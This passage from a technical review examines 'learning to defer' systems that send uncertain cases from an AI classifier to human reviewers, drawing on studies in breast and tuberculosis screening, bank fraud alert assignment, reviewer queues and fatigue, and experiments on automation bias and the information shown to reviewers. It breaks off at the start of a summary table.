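The paper describes deferral to one reader as more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of that reader's workload, but this claim needs caution. In that setting, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. The study treated differences of up to five percentage points as acceptable, but a screening programme might not.

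The New York sensitivities are much higher partly because that study counted only cancers confirmed within 120 days. They are also imprecise because they rest on few cancers. The figures match finding 29 of 30 cancers for CoDoC and the clinicians, and 26 of 30 for the classifier. The 6.4-point gain in specificity over the clinicians in the table is more reliable because it comes from thousands of healthy women.

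For tuberculosis, the team used chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half of them for testing. Radiologists and five commercial systems had each judged who needed a sputum test, and everyone had taken the test. All five systems did better than the radiologists overall, but deferral raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 points without an important loss of sensitivity. That required a radiologist to read roughly one X-ray in three or four.

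Deferral did not help the two strongest classifiers. To test whether a better rejector could have helped, the team let CoDoC choose up to ten separate deferral ranges and tune them on the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage. Its performance was still very close to that of the classifiers alone, so no rule based only on their scores could have improved on them much. A rejector that examined the images might still find cases on which radiologists do better.

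### What the simulation assumes

The clinicians in these datasets did not know that anyone would later treat some of their readings as deferrals. The British readers saw an ordinary mix of mammograms, about 1.6% of them from women with cancer. A reader who received only deferred cases would see a higher proportion of difficult images and might recall more or fewer women as a result. The simulation reuses the original decisions and assumes that they would stay the same. It also assumes that the clinician does not see the classifier's output, although the information a system shows reviewers can change their decisions.

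The research also leaves out some disadvantages of not deferring. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may notice another disease, which a system built for tuberculosis would not report. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" and note that it did not take place in real clinics.

### Screening in practice

Two recent studies used classifiers in working breast-screening programmes, but neither tested deferral. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the system rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The system displayed no prediction for uncertain examinations, which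 resembles deferral, but radiologists read every examination, including those tagged as normal.

With the system, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. They chose for each examination whether to use it, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment for those choices. Much of the gain may have come from the alerts, which preceded 204 diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the group with AI. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. Alerts work in the opposite direction to deferral, since they prompt an apparently confident radiologist to reconsider when the classifier's confidence is high.

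Judging by the published counts, human reading seems to add least for examinations tagged as normal. Screening found 45 cancers among these 262,055 examinations, or about one in 5,800, compared with one in 70 among the rest. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. This is another simulation, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well if they saw no easy ones.

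In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography classifier at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its cut-off using 2016 data, and in 2023 it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they changed the cut-off, and the classifier's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

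A similar shift in scores would put CoDoC's deferral range in the wrong place. The team could correct the cut-off quickly because recall rates are available immediately. A hospital would also need recent confirmed results to re-estimate where clinicians do better than the AI, and cancers that screening missed may take years to appear.

Kelly and colleagues also found evidence that people and the classifier make different mistakes, which deferral depends on. In a simulation on 115,973 past mammograms, they replaced the second reader with the classifier. This arrangement found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. It also required 60% more readings to settle disagreements. The British screening software required a reason for each recall, which the classifier did not provide.

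### Measuring whether deferral helped

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, evaluate deferral by asking how accurate the decisions on the deferred cases would have been without it. Once a deferring system is in use, comparing the reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases with the classifier's accuracy on the cases it kept is misleading. In the invented example, the reviewer was 65% accurate and the classifier 95%, yet deferral helped.

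If the system logs the classifier's answer on deferred cases, and the true classes later become known, the calculation is simple:

effect on deferred cases = reviewer's accuracy on them − classifier's accuracy on them

On the hard X-rays, the reviewer is right 65% of the time and the classifier 60%, a difference of 5 points. Multiplying this by the share of cases deferred, 20%, gives the one-point gain in overall accuracy. If the reviewer were right on only 55% of the hard X-rays, deferring them would lower accuracy on those cases by 5 points.

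An auditor may not have the classifier's answers on deferred cases, for example because a company won't share them. The auditor can then use a method called regression discontinuity. Most systems compute a score for how strongly a case calls for deferral and defer cases above a threshold. Cases just below and just above the threshold should be nearly alike. If the classifier is right on 72% of the cases just below it and the reviewer is right on 78% of those just above, the estimated effect of deferral at the threshold is 6 points. In practice, the auditor fits a line to the accuracy on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

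The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. If the hospital also took a second X-ray of every patient above it, the 6 points would include the benefit of the extra image. Data can disprove this assumption but cannot prove it. The method also needs many cases. With 200 cases on each side, the 95% interval for the 6-point effect would run from about −2.5 to 14.5, so deferral might have done harm.

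The result applies only to cases near the threshold, but it shows which way to move the threshold. Deferring slightly more cases would raise accuracy if deferral has a positive effect at the threshold, and deferring fewer would if the effect is negative. When each review has a cost, the rule derived earlier implies that the effect at the best threshold equals that cost.

Palomba and colleagues applied both methods to seven deferring systems and five datasets. On a set of chest X-rays, when the best system deferred about 20% of cases, reviewers were 20.9 percentage points more accurate on those cases than the classifier would have been. The effect was 26.2 points for men. For women it was smaller and not statistically significant, which doesn't rule out a benefit, so the paper's conclusion that deferral benefited only the men is too strong. On photographs of galaxies, where the classifier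 was better than the people, deferring more than about 30% of cases made the results worse. Comparisons at the threshold were mostly inconclusive on the real datasets, probably in part because they had too few cases.

### When neither is reliable

In the invented example, the reviewer is the better choice for the hard X-rays but still gets 70 of the 200 wrong. The deferral rule compares only two options, and both can be poor. A hospital can extend the rule by adding other options and choosing the one with the lowest expected loss. The table shows this comparison for a hard X-ray, using invented loss values.

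| Option | Probability of error | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One reviewer | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| No decision yet, new X-ray in six months | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ultrasound, then one reviewer | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The third row assumes two possible answers and reviewers who are each right 65% of the time and make mistakes independently. The first two reviewers agree on 54.5% of cases and are right on 78% of those. If they make the same mistakes because the image does not show what they need to see, they always agree but are right only 65% of the time. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence when both have seen only the same poor image.

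Additional readers help in breast screening. In the British data, double reading was more sensitive than the first reader alone (67.6% versus 62.7%) and also more specific. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior radiologist. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, 54,337 examinations went to such a discussion, and about 64% of them led to no further tests. The other women returned for tests such as ultrasound or MRI, and 15% of them had cancer.

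Further tests are the better choice when the X-ray lacks the necessary information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends learning to defer so that the system chooses both a reviewer and any extra information to request. Extra information is worth requesting for a given reviewer only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for requesting it. It can also change which reviewer is best. Suppose an ultrasound reduces one radiologist's error rate on hard cases from 30% to 25% and another's from 35% to 10%. If the penalty for an ultrasound is 0.15, the first radiologist's lowest expected loss is 0.30, without the scan, and the second's is 0.25, with it. A system that first chose the radiologist who is better without the scan, and then decided whether to request one, would miss the best combination. Montreuil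 and colleagues tested their method on tasks such as finding passages for fact-checking, so its value for medical images is unknown.

Postponing a decision is reasonable if waiting does little harm and a later examination is likely to be clearer. The postponement needs a date and a person responsible for it, because a woman who receives neither a result nor an appointment goes untreated, just as if the radiologist had found her healthy.

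## Bank fraud alerts: deferring to a limited number of analysts

A bank with only a few fraud analysts can't consider each alert separately, as the hospital in the last section could with each X-ray, because an alert sent to the best analyst takes time that another alert may need more. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) present DeCCaF, a system that assigns a whole batch of alerts at once. Their study used synthetic analysts, whose decisions were all generated by a program.

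### The alerts and the analysts

The team used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. Of these, 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert model flags suspicious applications for review, and the bank accepts the rest automatically. In one setting, the team chose the alert threshold so that the model would flag 5% of legitimate applications. The model then flagged 52% of the frauds in later months, so almost half of them never reached DeCCaF or an analyst.

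The main setting gives a missed fraud a weight of 1 and the rejection of a legitimate applicant a weight of 0.057, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 18 wrongful rejections. At that ratio, rejecting an applicant is the better choice when their probability of fraud is above 5.4%. The team also tested weights of 0.0114 and 0.285 for a wrongful rejection.

The program simulated each analyst by reversing each alert's true label with a probability that depended on the application and the alert model's score. The nine analysts weighted the features differently, so they were good at different cases. The team centred the analysts' average costs on the classifier's, with an upper limit of 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. Because the analysts were designed to be useful, the study cannot show how much real ones would add.

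Earlier methods for deferring to several reviewers normally needed every reviewer's decision on every training case, which few banks have, but DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's decision per case. The team gave each past alert to one randomly chosen analyst, which produced about 2,900 decisions per analyst, and trained a "human expertise model" on them. This model estimates the probability that a given analyst would be right about a given alert.

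A separate classifier estimates the probability of fraud. It trains on all the alerts, including those that analysts will probably decide. Training it jointly with the rejector, as Mozannar and Sontag do, would allow it to be inaccurate on those alerts, so it would decide them badly if analysts were absent.

### Why the best analyst should not always get the alert

DeCCaF chooses the assignment that maximises the sum of the estimated probabilities of a correct decision:

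maximise Σ P(correct | alert i, decision-maker j) × A(i, j)

A(i, j) is 1 if alert i goes to decision-maker j, and 0 otherwise. Each alert goes to exactly one decision-maker, either the classifier or an analyst, and each analyst receives a set number of alerts. The bank can change these numbers every day without retraining anything.

In this invented example, Maya and Tom each have time for three of six deferred alerts. The table gives each analyst's probability of being right and compares two ways of assigning the alerts.

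| Alert | Maya | Tom | Maya's advantage | Better analyst with a free place | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | Maya | Tom |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | Maya | Maya |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 | Maya | Tom |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.25 | Tom | Maya |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 | Tom | Maya |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | Tom | Tom |
| Expected correct decisions | | | | 4.65 | 4.95 |

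Maya is the better choice for five of the six alerts. If the bank works down the list and gives each alert to the better analyst with room for another, Maya has no room after the third alert, and Tom gets two alerts he handles badly. The assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions gives Maya the alerts on which Tom would do much worse. Tom takes alert 1, although Maya is more likely to be right about it than about any other alert. If both analysts had unlimited time, the expected number of correct decisions would be 5.05, so the limit lowers it by only 0.10.

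The assignment can change if some mistakes cost more than others. If a mistake on alert 1 cost ten times as much as a mistake on any other alert, Maya's advantage on alert 1 would count as 0.50, and she should take that alert instead of alert 5.

DeCCaF accounts for costs by giving fraudulent cases a weight of 1 in training and legitimate ones a weight of 0.057. For a single alert, this leads to the right choice of decision-maker. But the published algorithm then adds up the resulting probabilities with equal weight for every alert. An alert with a 50% probability of fraud has an average weight of 0.53, compared with 0.10 for one with a 5% probability, so the same gain in probability should count about five times as much on the first alert. Because the algorithm omits this factor, its assignment may not have the lowest expected cost even if all the estimates are right.

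### Results with synthetic analysts

Alves and colleagues compared DeCCaF with four alternatives. One rejects every flagged application, one leaves every decision to the classifier, and one assigns alerts at random within the capacity limits. The fourth, one-vs-all, trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each alert to the highest-scoring decision-maker with capacity left. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts.

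| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrongful rejection | Reject all | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
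| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row, but in the first row its cost was almost the same as that of random assignment. When a wrongful rejection cost only 0.0114, the human expertise model could not reliably predict when an analyst would be right. Any gain there probably came from choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier.

One-vs-all did no better than random assignment in three of the six rows. Alves and colleagues attribute DeCCaF's advantage to modelling all the analysts together. However, DeCCaF also assigns the whole batch at once, while one-vs-all assigns alerts one at a time, so the comparison does not show which difference produced the advantage.

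The costs in the table exclude the analysts' time. The test required every system that used analysts to give each of them about a tenth of the alerts, so people decided about 90 of every 100. In the second row, those 90 reviews reduced the cost of errors from 4.58 to 3.4, a saving of 0.013 per review. The reviews were worthwhile only if each cost less than about a quarter as much as a wrongful rejection. A system that could defer fewer alerts would probably save more per review.

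DeCCaF could also make a skilled analyst look bad, because giving the hardest alerts to the most skilled person would raise that person's error rate. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new training data.

### Routing by reason code

DeCCaF does not use the reason for a deferral. A bank could add a fixed rule that sends novel alerts to an investigator, who can phone the applicant or contact another bank, and ambiguous alerts to a specialist in the suspected type of fraud, such as stolen identities. But if five alerts are coded as novel and the investigator can take only three, the rule doesn't determine which two go elsewhere. An alert with the wrong code would also go to the wrong person.

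The bank could instead give the code to the human expertise model as another input. The model could then learn whether the investigator does better on alerts with the novelty code, and the assignment would still stay within everyone's capacity. This should work better for ambiguous alerts than for novel ones. The analysts' records contain few cases like a novel alert, so the estimate of who would be right is also unreliable, and a fixed rule may be safer.

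None of the studies in this section tests routing by reason code. A bank could test it by sending a random sample of novel and ambiguous alerts to each type of reviewer and comparing the reviewers' error rates.

### When the queue grows

A daily capacity limit does not account for how long each case waits. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include waiting as a cost. In their model, a language model answers a series of questions, and the system either accepts each answer or sends the question to a queue for experts. It defers when

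probability of error > (cost of review + expected cost of added waiting) / cost of an error

In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. In the final round, when no later questions can join the queue, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Cases already waiting | Expected wait | Cost of review and waiting | Defer if accuracy is below |
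|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 0.31 | 69% |
| 5 | 16.1 rounds | 0.73 | 27% |

The thresholds in earlier rounds can only be the same or lower, because a deferral may also delay later questions. The system might therefore defer an answer in the morning and accept one with the same confidence in the afternoon. Recording only "low confidence" as the reason would not explain the difference, so the log should also include the queue length.

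The system has to learn how accurate the language model is at each confidence level, but it only gets feedback on answers that an expert has reviewed. If it overestimates the accuracy at some level, it may stop deferring those answers and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues therefore uses a cautiously low estimate until it has enough reviews.

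A simulation of the queue used real language-model answers to mathematical and medical questions. When experts worked more slowly than questions arrived, algorithms that took the queue into account generally did much better than those that ignored it. On the medical questions, where confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, a version that treated confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version that learned from reviews. The simulation assumes that experts are always right, even on hard cases.

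### Reviewers who tire, change or go home

DeCCaF assumes that an analyst is as accurate at the end of a shift as at the beginning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled. Accuracy rises during a warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, a 100-case session, it starts at 90%, approaches 100% after five reviews and is about 73% after 60. The rejector receives the case and the number of reviews so far, and learns by trial and error to maximise accuracy while keeping the share of deferrals within set limits. Deferring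 an easy case early can be a mistake because it leaves the reviewer more tired for a hard one later.

This method was more accurate than four existing ones at every coverage level on four sets of images. But the reviewers were simulated, and their accuracy depended only on workload, not on how hard the image was, which makes deferral look more useful than it would be with real people.

Mou and colleagues use a recurrent network as the rejector, which carries information from one case to the next without assuming a particular fatigue curve. It also receives the result of the reviewer's last checked decision. They tested it on everyday photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy changed over time like that of three real people. The system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a method that ignored time. When the team replayed the three people's actual answers, the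 gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of this gain came from learning when the reviewer's accuracy usually falls. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's decisions reduced the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but a system that rarely defers would be slow to detect that a reviewer's accuracy had recovered. Feedback would also arrive late in fraud work, since a bank may need weeks to discover that an approved account was fraudulent.

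Analysts may also be unavailable. DeCCaF can set an absent analyst's capacity to zero, but it needs past decisions from everyone on the team. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns while in use. For each case, it receives a list of the available experts, scores them alongside its own possible answers, and usually chooses the one with the highest score. It sometimes chooses at random to learn about the other options, because it finds out only whether the option it picked was right.

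Their main result is a limit on how much more loss this system incurs than the best fixed rule of the same type. Under their assumptions, the total extra loss over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the limit on the average extra loss per case falls to a tenth when the number of cases rises a thousandfold. A bank would have to accept that some early alerts go to the wrong person so that the system can learn.

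### The cost of the whole path

A bank choosing between two classifiers needs to know how much review each would require. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to measure this. Their framework, READY, which they developed at the company Scale AI, evaluates an AI system together with the people who review its work:

minimise the average cost per case, subject to reliability ≥ target

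The cost includes running the AI system and human review. Reliability is the share of cases that the whole process handles correctly, including those that people decide. READY uses one set of cases to find the cheapest review policy that meets the target, then fixes that policy and tests it on new cases. If no policy meets the target, the system does not qualify. A system that defers nearly everything, like the memory classifier, might qualify, but at a high cost.

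The team tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and stated its confidence. A policy then determined which answers went to a clinician.

| Model | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed to qualify at 76% |
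|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better indicator of its own mistakes. Both review rates are high for a target only about three points above the unreviewed accuracy. The statistical test may account for some of the reviews, since a policy normally has to score above 76% to provide convincing evidence that it reaches 76%.

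When a clinician only checks finished answers, READY can compare policies by replaying saved results instead of running the AI system again. The saved results do not show how long an audit would wait on a busy day, or how accurate a clinician's sixtieth review would be. The comparison accounts for queues and fatigue only if the designer adds them to the model of the reviewers.

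## Wildlife photographs and hospital patients: what reviewers are told

The simulated reviewers in the last section became less accurate as they tired. A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on what the screen shows alongside a deferred case. Simulations that reuse past decisions, such as CoDoC's, assume that what the screen shows has no effect on accuracy.

One reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Hiding the prediction on deferred cases should prevent this, but the reviewer still knows that the machine declined to classify the case and may infer something from that. Two experiments tested how people judge such cases, one with wildlife photographs and one with hospital patients.

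### Animals in camera photographs

Conservation projects use cameras that take a photograph whenever something moves nearby. In the Snapshot Serengeti collection, about seven photographs in ten contain no animal, because wind or heat set off the camera. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a set of models that together score how likely a photograph is to contain an animal. Their rejector defers a photograph if its score lies between two thresholds. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. The models were right on 57.7% of the deferred photographs and 97.8% of the rest.

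The team then recruited 198 people online. Each judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. The screen showed the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The table gives the share of photographs that participants judged correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The figures in the first column come from the paper, and those in the second are derived from its other averages.

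| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not announced | 58.4% | about 56.6% |
| Deferral announced | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Averaged over the other factor, telling them about the deferral raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and showing them the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Even in the best condition, people were wrong on 38% of the photographs, because the deferred photographs were hard for them too.

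Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the notice expected a difficult photograph and so concentrated harder. The researchers did not record how long people spent on each photograph, which would have helped to test this. The design may also have made the notice more effective than it would be at work. Nobody told the participants that the model had deferred all 80 photographs, so the 40 with a notice stood out. In a real queue, every case would carry the notice, and the extra care might wear off.

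### When a prediction misleads

Showing predictions did harm because of the photographs that the model had classified wrongly. On those, showing reviewers a prediction without a deferral notice lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, it raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points.

Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often people already agreed with the model. Without any message, participants agreed with it on 69.6% of the photographs it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more people's answers. Participants also followed the model more often when they were unsure of their own answer, and deferral tends to select cases people are unsure about.

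The notice seems to have given participants some protection from being misled by wrong predictions. Their accuracy on the wrongly classified photographs averaged 50.6% in the other three conditions, including the one that showed the wrong prediction with the notice. Without the notice, participants had good reason to trust the model, because it had been right on nine of their ten practice photographs.

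These figures allow a rough estimate of when a prediction is worth showing. Let p be the share of deferred cases on which the model is right. If people respond as they did here, showing the prediction without a notice helps when

5.1 × p > 8.7 × (1 − p), or equivalently p > 0.63.

The team chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Across all deferred photographs, the model was right 57.7% of the time. At that rate, showing reviewers its predictions would have lowered their accuracy by about 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 points in the experiment.

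The break-even point was higher in a study of text. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases from shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. An invented program, whose output the researchers controlled, suggested the right label for 20 clear phrases. For ten ambiguous phrases, such as one asking for quality whatever the brand, it gave one group right suggestions, another group wrong suggestions and a third group none. Accuracy on the ambiguous phrases was 76% with right suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 points, while right ones raised it by 7, an increase that could be due to chance. On these numbers, showing a suggestion improves accuracy overall only if the suggestion is right at least 79% of the time.

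Few deferred predictions are that accurate. A calibrated two-class classifier that defers whenever its top probability is below 0.8 is right on between 50% and 80% of the deferred cases. Nearly all of these predictions fall below the break-even point for the shopping phrases, and many fall below the one for the photographs.

Asking reviewers whether a prediction swayed them would not reveal the problem, because 56% of the group that received wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them. Participants also rated the program as equally competent and trustworthy whether or not it abstained, so a developer has little reason to fear that withholding weak suggestions will damage the program's reputation.

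### "The model defers to you"

Acute respiratory failure is a dangerous condition in which the lungs fail to supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. A classifier can be reliable on one condition and unreliable on another in the same patient.

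In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested deferral in this setting with 259 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at American hospitals. Each participant worked through nine written cases drawn from 45 real patients. Each case included the patient's history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely each of the three conditions was and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the true diagnoses.

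Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the team randomly assigned each clinician to one of two versions of a diagnostic model. One version gave 125 clinicians a score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The other gave 134 clinicians the message "the model defers to you" in place of any unreliable score.

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by comparing the model's 135 predictions with the true diagnoses, rather than by using a real rejector. About 10% of the 28 they chose were correct, compared with about 91% of the other 107. This let them study how people respond to a deferral without the effects of a poor rejector. A hospital could not use this method, since it would need to know the diagnoses in advance. Its rejector would withhold more correct predictions and let more wrong ones through.

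The table gives the results for the 28 predictions that the model could withhold.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 points, which is clear evidence of automation bias in trained clinicians. Withholding them removed the increase in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatments. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment for the condition, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the model deferred, about as many as when the screen showed a prediction that was usually wrong.

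The rise in missed treatments is statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. The 55% figure also fits poorly with the two error rates. If 41% of patients who needed no treatment got it and 42% of those who needed it did not, about 58% or 59% of decisions should be correct. The mismatch probably arises because separate statistical models produced the three estimates, and it is another reason to give most weight to the missed treatments.

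The diagnoses show why overall accuracy is not enough to judge a deferral system. When the model deferred, clinicians' accuracy returned to about its level without AI (62% versus 63%), but they missed more diagnoses (46% versus 39%) and raised fewer false alarms (21% versus 28%). Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but both suggest that clinicians leaned towards "no disease" when the model gave no score.

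### Why clinicians missed treatments

One of the two explanations Jabbour and colleagues offer is that clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the model had found nothing. The survey did not let them use the version that deferred until they chose the answer saying that, after a deferral, the condition could be present or absent and they should make their own assessment. But someone can choose the right answer in the instructions and still treat an empty space as a "no" several patients later.

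The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely if it comes to mind easily. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure, a score of 20 for COPD, and a deferral on pneumonia. Heart failure is enough to explain the breathlessness, so the clinician orders diuretics and stops looking. The patient gets no antibiotics, although the clinician might have considered pneumonia if the screen had been blank.

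The two explanations need different remedies. A clinician who misreads the deferral needs a clearer message, such as "pneumonia not assessed". If the visible scores draw attention away from the deferred condition, rewording the message may not help, and the system might instead ask the clinician to decide about pneumonia before showing the other two scores. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every clinician who saw a deferral also saw at least one score for the same patient, or could have noticed that other patients had complete scores.

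Experience with decision-support tools may matter. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was older and included more men and more doctors, so something other than experience may explain the difference. The researchers also did not design the study to compare these groups. They suggest that training could help if it taught clinicians to keep considering the conditions on which a model defers.

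The order of the cases leaves some doubt about the cause. The cases without AI always came first, so if clinicians ordered fewer treatments as the survey went on, that would look like an effect of the deferral message. On the 107 mostly correct predictions, missed treatments fell from 15% to 11% in the later cases, but seeing the predictions helped clinicians there, so the fall doesn't rule out an effect of case order. A group that judged all nine cases without AI would have shown whether treatment decisions changed as the survey went on.

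Announcing deferral helped in the wildlife experiment and did harm in the hospital experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. Participants in the wildlife experiment had one question to answer about each photograph, and knowing that the model had deferred did not favour either answer. In the hospital experiment there were three questions about each patient, and the model answered some of them. Bondi and colleagues also report only overall accuracy, so their published results would not show whether participants missed more animals while raising fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

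### A queue full of the same class

A reviewer's judgment can also depend on the cases that came before. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested whether an uneven mix of deferred cases makes people less accurate. They first checked whether deferral produces such a mix, using three deferral methods on a set of chest X-rays. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, made up 3.2% of the training cases. With coverage set at 90%, the methods deferred about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the pneumothorax cases.

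Even so, the rare class may still be less than half of the queue. If pneumothorax is also 3.2% of new cases, at these rates it would make up about 12% to 15% of the deferred X-rays. In a set of galaxy photographs, however, the team removed most examples of one class from the training data, and that class then made up about 90% of the deferred photographs under two of the three methods.

The team randomly assigned 226 people to three groups, and each person classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth (having visible structure, such as spiral arms). All participants were told at the start that an AI model had passed these photographs to a person. They weren't told what the mix would be or whether their answers were right. The two figures marked "about" are inferred from the published averages.

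| Photographs in the queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worst on whichever class was more common in their queue, which accounts for the overall drop of 9 or 10 points. This pattern is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, tend to miss it.

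The participants' answers were much closer to an even split than the photographs were. They answered "smooth" about 57% of the time in the queue that was 90% smooth, and "non-smooth" about 60% of the time in the queue that was 90% non-smooth.

Pesenti and colleagues think this may be the test-taker's effect. A student who has chosen option B several times in a row may start to doubt a correct B, because test answers are not supposed to repeat like that. As evidence, they report that in the uneven queues, participants' switches from one answer to the other were more often wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This did not happen in the balanced queue.

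But the mix of photographs could produce the same pattern even if long runs had no effect. In the mostly smooth queue, long runs are usually runs of "smooth" and end with a "non-smooth" answer. Judging from the table, "non-smooth" was right only about 20% of the time in that queue, because so few of the galaxies were non-smooth. Participants may also have compared each galaxy with the ones they had just seen, so that a slightly uneven galaxy looked non-smooth among many very smooth ones. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

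If radiologists behaved like these participants, those at a hospital whose deferred X-rays are mostly of healthy lungs would call too many of them abnormal. The effect could be smaller for radiologists, who know that most diseases are rare and may not expect an even split. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven, but they have not tested this. A hospital could also mix in some cases that the classifier decided itself, but reviewers would then have more cases to review.

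### Choosing what to show

A designer can show the reviewer the prediction with its explanation, only the reason code, only the fact that the machine deferred, or nothing. The table lists which of these the experiments tested.

| Shown with the deferred case | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
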